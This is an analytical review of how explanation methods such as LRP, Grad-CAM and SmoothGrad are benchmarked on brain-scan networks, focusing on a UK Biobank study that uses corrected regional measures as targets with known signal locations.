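Each benchmark study tests only the methods its researchers chose. *EXACT* (Clark, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a platform, run by Germany's national metrology institute, that is meant to fix this by letting anyone upload the code of an explanation method. The platform applies the method to a trained network and to test images whose masks are kept secret, then lists the scores on a leaderboard. When the paper was written, the team had tried the prototype only on the Tetris-like shapes of XAI-TRIS and planned to add the lesion images later.

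To avoid penalizing a heatmap for marking only the lesion the network used, the platform uses a measure called importance mass accuracy. This is the share of all attribution that lies inside the mask. A heatmap that marks just one lesion out of five now scores 1 instead of 0.2, but it gets the same score if the network ignored that lesion.

Clark and colleagues acknowledge that networks also use suppressors, which their masks leave out. But they infer this from the explanations, and the platform exists because nobody knows whether such explanations are right.

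Even if the masks are secret, someone could upload a lesion detector that ignores the network. The platform could catch this with a randomisation check, since a lesion detector would produce the same heatmap for an untrained network.

### What failing an easy test proves

Supporters of such benchmarks can answer that a method that fails on a simple, controlled task should not be trusted on a harder one. There is some evidence that explanation methods do worse on harder tasks. *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods* (2021) found that they scored lower when natural images replaced a plain black background, even on tasks that required only simple reasoning. The researchers expected a further decline in more realistic settings.

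The answer works well against the claim that a method is reliable in general, because one clear failure refutes it. But the answer requires showing that the method failed, and a low score alone doesn't prove this, because the network may have used only one lesion or responded to the background.

Some real tasks are easier than this one in some ways. PatternLocal learns from how pixels vary together across many scans, so it works best when the relevant structure is always in the same place, and lesions at random positions are difficult for it. The hippocampus is in nearly the same position in every aligned scan, so PatternLocal might do better on Alzheimer's, although the disease is harder to see. Explaining in patches is also less of a problem for shrinkage that affects a whole lobe than for small lesions.

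A method that finds artificial bright patches in scans of young, healthy brains may still miss a slight thinning of the cortex in an old brain.

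## A test on 45,000 brain scans with known signal locations

Multiple sclerosis and ageing can both enlarge the ventricles, so a network that estimates people's age from brain scans might mistake a patient's large ventricles for a sign of old age. Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained such a network and found that whether it appeared to make this mistake depended on which explanation method they used.

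They compared 142 patients with healthy people matched for sex, age, education, income and several other characteristics. They made a heatmap for each person, kept only the positive attributions, and tested at every voxel whether these differed between the two groups. According to LRP, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation, the ventricles raised the predicted age more in patients than in healthy people. SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input × Gradient indicated the opposite, which would mean that the network had learned to discount this effect of the disease. The methods disagreed in the same way on a second network trained from a different random start.

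Siegel and colleagues write that the two accounts can't both be true. In principle they could be, if the ventricles' effect on the predicted age had levelled off, because the gradient for the ventricles would then be zero. But DeepLift compares a scan with a reference scan, so it should still attribute part of the prediction to the ventricles in that case, and its results agreed with SmoothGrad's.

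Keeping only positive attributions could also remove relevant SmoothGrad values. These values are positive at voxels where a brighter scan would raise the predicted age. Fluid is dark on this type of scan, so if more fluid raises the network's predicted age, the gradient is negative and the researchers would have discarded it. They got similar results when they ignored the signs of the attributions, so this doesn't explain the split either.

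### Changing the target instead of the scan

To judge the methods, Siegel and colleagues needed networks for which they knew what a heatmap should highlight. Inserting lesions into the scans would make this known but alter the scans, so they changed what the networks had to predict instead. They used scans of 45,760 people from UK Biobank, a large British research collection that also supplies software-generated measurements of each brain region's volume, thickness, area or brightness.

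These raw measurements make poor targets because a network can predict the volume of the hippocampus fairly well from the size of the head or the ventricles. A heatmap that highlights the ventricles could therefore be wrong, or it could correctly show what the network used.

The researchers therefore subtracted whatever the rest of the brain could predict. For the hippocampus, they started with 99 measurements of deep brain structures and removed all those of the hippocampus, on both sides. They summarised the rest with principal component analysis, which finds the main patterns in which measurements rise and fall together. One such component might be overall brain size. A linear regression then estimated each person's hippocampal volume from these components, and the difference between the actual and the estimated volume became the corrected measure. Two invented people show the effect:

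| Person | Actual volume | Estimated from the rest of the brain | Corrected measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 cm³ | 4.3 cm³ | −0.3 |
| B | 3.8 cm³ | 3.5 cm³ | +0.3 |

A has the larger hippocampus but the lower corrected measure, and the network has to learn to predict the corrected measure.

The researchers prepared ten corrected measures this way. Four were volumes (hippocampus, caudate, brain stem and lateral ventricle), two were the brightness of deep structures (pallidum and putamen), and the other four were the thickness or area of folds in the cortex. The pool for the cortical measures held 444 measurements. The researchers chose how many components to remove by looking at maps of which voxels correlated with the corrected measure, and stopped where the correlations were best confined to the target region. They removed between 15 and 75 components for the deep structures and between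 100 and 425 for the cortical measures.

### Deleting the region

As a check, the researchers set the target region to zero in every scan and trained new networks on the altered scans. They measured success with R², the share of the variation between people that a network predicts. R² fell from 0.74 to 0.00 for the brightness of the pallidum, and to 0.04 or less for eight of the other nine measures. For the brain stem, it fell only from 0.77 to 0.31, so a good deal of information about it remained elsewhere in the scan.

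The researchers also deleted a margin around each region, which makes the check less precise. They give the margin's width as 20 millimetres in one place and 2 in another. A ball with a volume of 4 cm³, about the size of a hippocampus, has a radius of about 1 cm. A 20-millimetre margin would increase the radius to 3 cm and the deleted volume to about 110 cm³. If that was the margin, the check shows only that the signal lies somewhere near the target, possibly in a neighbouring structure. The networks in the check also had 18 layers, while those the researchers later explained had 50, and a larger network might find traces that a smaller one misses.

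### From single regions to brain age

The ten corrected measures make up the first of four stages. All ten networks received the same kind of scan but had to predict different regions, so a method that ignored the network and always highlighted the hippocampus would pass one task and fail the other nine. Comparisons with Alzheimer's anatomy lack this safeguard.

The second stage created two artificial diseases, each combining two corrected measures. In one, people counted as ill if the area of the gyrus rectus, a fold at the base of the frontal lobe, was above the 60th percentile and the volume of the caudate was at or below the 40th. The researchers excluded everyone who fell between these percentiles on either measure, leaving 7,407 patients and 21,839 controls. The other disease combined a thick postcentral gyrus with a small hippocampus.

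The networks reached accuracies of 83 and 80 per cent, compared with 75 per cent for labelling everyone healthy. Siegel and colleagues call these accuracies high, but the gains are modest. Half of the people with a small caudate are healthy, so knowing only its volume, even exactly, couldn't raise accuracy above 75 per cent. The gains therefore show that the networks used both regions, and a faithful heatmap should highlight both. This makes the test fairer than the one with inserted lesions, where one lesion was enough to classify a slice.

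In the third stage, the networks predicted the volume of real white matter hyperintensities. Software had outlined these lesions in each person's scan, and the outlines served as the answer key. The researchers did not correct this target for the rest of the brain, so a network could in theory have estimated it from signs of age. But with an R² of 0.93, it almost certainly detected the lesions themselves, because people of the same age differ widely in how many they have.

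The fourth stage is ordinary brain-age prediction. The correct regions are unknown, so the researchers compared the heatmaps with published findings about ageing.

### Missed regions and false alarms

Siegel and colleagues scored the heatmaps in three ways. One score, relevance mass accuracy, is the share of a heatmap's attribution that falls inside the target region, and it works like the EXACT platform's importance mass accuracy. If 150 of a heatmap's 200 units of attribution fall inside the region, the score is 0.75.

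The hit rate is the share of people for whom the target ranks among the three most highlighted regions. The researchers ranked each region by the 99th percentile of its attributions, a value that only the top 1 per cent of its voxels exceed.

To calculate the false-alarm rate, they widened the target by 2 cm and took the 99th percentile of the attributions inside that area. A heatmap counted as a false alarm if any voxel outside the area exceeded this value. For example, if the 99th percentile is 0.8, a single voxel of 0.9 in the opposite hemisphere is enough. The wide margin makes the measure lenient about near misses, but it is strict about isolated peaks, since one counts the same as many.

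The table gives the hit and false-alarm rates for eight of the corrected measures, omitting those for the brain stem and the ventricle. The second column, from the researchers' check of the correction, shows what share of the voxels that correlated with the corrected measure lay in the target area.

| Corrected measure | Correlated voxels in target area | False alarms, four LRP versions | False alarms, SmoothGrad | Hits, last-layer Grad-CAM | Hits, SmoothGrad |
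|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum brightness | 100% | 0.11–0.45 | 0.01 | 0.71 | 0.99 |
| Putamen brightness | 97% | 0.26–0.48 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Caudate volume | 99% | 0.29–0.59 | 0.00 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Hippocampus volume | 90% | 0.41–0.72 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Short insular gyrus thickness | 52% | 0.86–0.99 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.99 |
| Postcentral gyrus thickness | 60% | 0.63–0.86 | 0.22 | 0.14 | 1.00 |
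| Orbital gyrus area | 96% | 0.23–0.35 | 0.05 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| Gyrus rectus area | 97% | 0.08–0.22 | 0.02 | 0.61 | 0.99 |

SmoothGrad found the target in almost everyone, whichever region it was. Grad-CAM's hit rate averaged 0.38 but varied widely between regions. It found the caudate in 84 per cent of people and the neighbouring putamen in none.

The coarseness of Grad-CAM's maps was an obvious possible cause of its misses, so the researchers also applied it to earlier layers, where the maps have more detail. When they used the third of the network's four blocks of layers, the hit rate rose from 0.06 to 0.65 for the hippocampus but fell from 0.84 to 0.08 for the caudate. No single layer worked for all regions, and a researcher who didn't know where the signal was couldn't tell which layer to use.

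Grad-CAM's design may add to the problem. It keeps only the positive part of its map, which suits a question like "why is this a dog?" But a corrected measure can be above or below average, and for someone with an unusually small caudate, Grad-CAM may discard the evidence that lowers the prediction.

Before scoring, the researchers blurred the heatmaps, dropped the signs of the attributions and kept only the top 1 per cent of voxels. They had tried several cut-offs and chose this one because it gave the highest scores in nearly all cases. Choosing a cut-off this way inflates the scores, but it did so for every method. The ranking stayed the same when they used each method's best cut-off for each task.

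The cut-off limits what relevance mass accuracy can show. A scan on the standard grid has 182 × 218 × 182 voxels, so the top 1 per cent covers about 72 cm³, while the caudate on one side is about 4 cm³. Even in a very good heatmap, most of the voxels kept must lie outside the caudate, and the score depends on how faint they are.

The differences between SmoothGrad and the other two methods were highly significant (p < 0.00001), which is hardly surprising with more than 4,500 people in most of the test sets. The significance test accounts for variation between people but not between training runs, and Eitel and Ritter found that heatmaps can change considerably from one run to another.

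### Attributions outside the target

Siegel and colleagues write that any attribution outside the target "can be confidently interpreted as a failure" of the explanation method. The test's design doesn't fully support this, because a network needs information from the rest of the brain to predict how far a hippocampus departs from what those other regions would suggest.

Suppose a person's hippocampal volume is the sum of two independent parts with equal variance, one shared with the rest of the brain and one specific to the hippocampus. The network has to predict only the second part.

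| What the network sees | Best possible R² |
|---|---|
| Hippocampus only | 0.5 |
| Rest of the brain only | 0 |
| Both | 1 |

The rest of the brain is a suppressor variable here. It predicts nothing alone but doubles R² when combined with the hippocampus. Deleting the hippocampus therefore lowers R² to zero, as in the researchers' check, so the check can't show that a network ignores the rest of the brain.

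Siegel and colleagues concede in their supplement that the corrected measures require this kind of context, and that it is a plausible source of attributions outside the target. They reply that suppressor variables are rather technical, and that explanations in medicine should favour regions directly and meaningfully related to the target. Many doctors would agree, but under this standard a heatmap can lose points for correctly showing which regions the network used for context, as in the benchmark by Wilming and colleagues.

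Some of LRP's false alarms could be of this kind. They tended to appear at high-contrast boundaries such as those of the ventricles and the brain stem, and a network that needs to estimate general shrinkage could easily use the ventricles. The three measures with the least localised signal (insular thickness, postcentral thickness and hippocampal volume) also had the three highest false-alarm rates with every version of LRP. The networks may really have used distant tissue where the correction worked less well. The network for insular thickness was also the weakest, with an R² of 0.27, so it may have learned little that a heatmap could show.

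Context is unlikely to explain all the false alarms, though. Input × Gradient should also highlight the tissue that supplies the context, yet it did well on the same networks. SmoothGrad should highlight some of that tissue too, since changing the context would change the output. However, a network might gather context from a very large area, with a tiny attribution at each voxel, and the cut-off would then remove those attributions from the heatmaps.

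The study did not retrain the network on scans with everything except the target region deleted. If R² for the hippocampus stayed at 0.72, the network could predict equally well without the rest of the brain, and the assumed signal location would be sound. If R² fell sharply, some of the attribution labeled "spurious" might be correct.

### How LRP's rules can create artefacts

The four versions of LRP differ in how they divide a neuron's relevance among its inputs. For example, a neuron with a relevance of 1 might have two inputs, one contributing +3 and the other −0.01.

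| Rule | Input contributing +3 | Input contributing −0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the contributions (LRP-0) | 1.003 | −0.003 |
| Positive contributions only (z+) | 1 | 0 |
| Positive and negative shares kept apart (α2β1) | 2 | −1 |

The α2β1 rule gives the positive inputs, as a group, twice the original relevance and the negative inputs, as a group, minus the original relevance, however small their contributions are. In the example, once the software drops the signs, an input that hardly mattered gets half as much attribution as the one that produced the output. Over dozens of layers, such distortions could add up until the explanation highlights places the network barely used.

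Sarpong and Commey note that some LRP rules can assign relevance even to a feature the model ignores. The "flat" rule, which two of the four versions apply in the first layer, can do this because it divides relevance equally among all the voxels a filter covers. Yet these two versions had fewer false alarms than their counterparts in all eight tasks. Equal division blurs isolated peaks, and under the researchers' definition one peak is enough for a false alarm.

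Siegel and colleagues blame the combinations of LRP rules that have become standard for photographs, not LRP itself. Input × Gradient corresponds to LRP-0 throughout the network, and its good results suggest that the basic idea works on brain scans. The researchers offer three possible mechanisms but haven't yet separated them. The rules may pull relevance towards high-contrast edges or discard evidence that lowers the prediction, or unusually bright and dark voxels may magnify the relevance that reaches them.

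The team used the default settings of Zennit, a software library by researchers close to LRP's inventors, so the results apply to LRP as most people would run it. A careful user might do better with other settings. The team discussed the implementation with Grégoire Montavon and Wojciech Samek, two of the inventors, and moved its analysis of how much the settings affect LRP's results to a separate manuscript. The inventors don't seem to have published a reply.

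### A reversed ranking on photographs

Good results on photographs may explain why LRP and Grad-CAM are popular despite their poor results on brain scans. Siegel and colleagues ran the same methods on 7,769 photographs from ImageNet, using a two-dimensional version of their network and treating the outline of the main object as the correct location. LRP and Grad-CAM had high relevance mass accuracy on these photographs, and SmoothGrad did comparatively badly.

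The researchers call this a domain mismatch. A network for photographs builds up objects from edges and simple shapes, and its last layer responds to whole objects, which are usually large. Grad-CAM uses that layer. A white matter lesion is only a small patch of bright voxels, so a network might detect it in an early layer, and it may disappear in Grad-CAM's coarse map. LRP's developers refined its rules partly by judging which heatmaps outlined objects clearly. Many deep brain structures fade gradually into their surroundings, so a rule that favours sharp edges will tend to highlight the wrong places.

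This explanation is plausible, but the comparison changes much more than the type of picture:

- The photographs are flat and the brain scans are three-dimensional.
- The photograph network names an object, while most of the brain networks estimate a quantity.
- The researchers discarded negative attributions for photographs but counted them as positive for brain scans.
- The objects fill a larger part of the image than a caudate fills of a brain.

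LRP and Grad-CAM also did poorly on the artificial diseases, which are classification tasks like those on photographs, so the switch from classification to estimation can't be the whole cause. The effect of size could be tested similarly, by scoring the methods only on photographs in which the object fills as small a share of the image as a brain region does of a scan.

Siegel and colleagues built the brain tasks so that the signal would lie in the target, but nobody made sure that the photograph network used only the object. SmoothGrad could therefore have scored lower on photographs because it highlighted background that the network used.

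*Feature salience* also gives a reason to distrust the high scores of LRP and Grad-CAM. On photographs of cats and dogs, the main pattern in the heatmaps from Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP resembled the output of an edge filter that had no access to the network. Objects in photographs usually have more and stronger edges than their backgrounds, so an edge filter might also score well against their outlines. Siegel and colleagues didn't include an edge filter as a control.

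### Brain age and published signs of ageing

In the last stage, the researchers trained networks to predict age from the scans of 27,513 healthy people, and made heatmaps for 1,172 others. They ranked 101 brain regions by how strongly each heatmap highlighted them and counted how many of the top 17 were among 17 regions listed in a published analysis of ageing brains. They describe SmoothGrad's overlap as high.

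A random ranking would match 2.9 of the 17 regions on average (17 × 17 ÷ 101), or about 17 per cent. An untrained network, like the one Leonardsen and colleagues used as a control, would be a stricter baseline.

The list also favours some heatmaps over others. It contains most of the brain's deep structures, such as the thalamus, caudate, putamen and hippocampus, along with the fluid spaces, so a heatmap that always highlighted the middle of the head would do well. The list includes the cerebral cortex only as a single region, while the ranking also includes the cortex's individual folds. If a network detects thinning in one frontal fold and the heatmap shows this correctly, the fold takes up a place in the top 17 and counts as a miss, even though it is part of the cortex.

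Siegel and colleagues present this stage only as a plausibility check. Thomas and colleagues, whom they cite for the approach, found on functional scans that the more faithful methods agreed less with other evidence. High overlap with the literature therefore adds little to the case for SmoothGrad, which rests on the first three stages.

Regions are also a crude description of what a network detects. *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis* (2025) points out that a heatmap shows which voxels contributed to a brain-age estimate but not which biological features those voxels represent. A ventricle could be highlighted because of its size, its shape or lesions along its edge. To narrow down the possibilities, the study relates people's heatmaps to measurable features of their brains.

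### SmoothGrad or another gradient method

Siegel and colleagues call SmoothGrad, DeepLift and Input × Gradient reliable, but prefer SmoothGrad mainly because it needs no baseline. They argue that Input × Gradient compares each voxel with zero brightness, which indicates air or an imaging error rather than a normal brain.

That argument seems to overlook that they subtracted the average brightness, about 233, from every voxel before training. An input of zero therefore represents a voxel of average brightness, and black is a negative number. An all-zero input still doesn't look like a real brain, but it doesn't represent air either.

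SmoothGrad failed the faithfulness benchmark by Thomas and colleagues, which DeepLift, Input × Gradient and LRP passed. Thomas and colleagues tested the methods by setting voxels to zero, whereas Siegel and colleagues checked whether the highlights lay in the right region. DeepLift and Input × Gradient did well on both tests, so a researcher who can use only one method has at least as good a reason to choose one of them as to choose SmoothGrad.

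These results somewhat change how the multiple sclerosis heatmaps should be read. DeepLift, Input × Gradient and SmoothGrad, which passed the benchmark, all suggested that the network discounted the ventricles. LRP tends to highlight high-contrast boundaries, and patients with larger ventricles have more of them, so LRP could assign patients more relevance there whatever the network had learned. But the evidence is inconclusive, because the corrected measures used a different type of scan. It is also unclear how a network trained on healthy people would learn to discount a disease. Siegel and colleagues suggest that some people in the training data had the disease without a diagnosis. A direct test would be to edit a patient's scan to shrink the ventricles and see whether the predicted age falls.

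### Other networks and later practice

Siegel and colleagues repeated the main analyses with DenseNet-121, a convolutional network with a different pattern of connections, and found the same ranking. They did not test transformers. A University of Tübingen project running from 2026 to 2028, at the institute where several of the researchers work, plans to extend the benchmark to other architectures and release its tools. For now, other teams can't easily repeat the study because the preprint, released in August 2025, has placeholders where the links to the code and results should be.

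*Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) compares heatmaps for six networks, some of them transformers, with the outlines of brain tumours. It uses Grad-CAM and two related methods on 165 images, and Integrated Gradients and LIME on smaller samples. One of its measures is the share of images in which the highest attribution falls inside the tumour. It doesn't evaluate SmoothGrad or LRP, so it can't confirm the ranking.

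Siegel and colleagues checked two earlier reviews of brain-imaging studies and found that Grad-CAM and LRP were the most common explanation methods. In one review, Grad-CAM and its close relatives appeared 23 times, LRP five times and no other method more than three times. In *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging*, Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) reviewed about 409 studies published between 2017 and 2025 and found that researchers often choose a method without considering its known weaknesses. The benchmark has not obviously changed how researchers choose. In December 2025, Achara and colleagues still used Grad-CAM on the last convolutional block as their default method when searching for shortcuts, including on three-dimensional brain scans, with LRP as the alternative.

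A poor heatmap may do less harm for their purpose, because they compare average attributions between networks and don't interpret a single patient's highlights. But if Grad-CAM can miss the putamen in every person when the putamen is the target, it could also miss a region that a network uses as a shortcut. Researchers can use corrected measures to check this for a particular kind of network before relying on its heatmaps. The main requirements are thousands of scans with regional measurements and time to train the networks, which took Siegel and colleagues about two days for each of the smaller ones.
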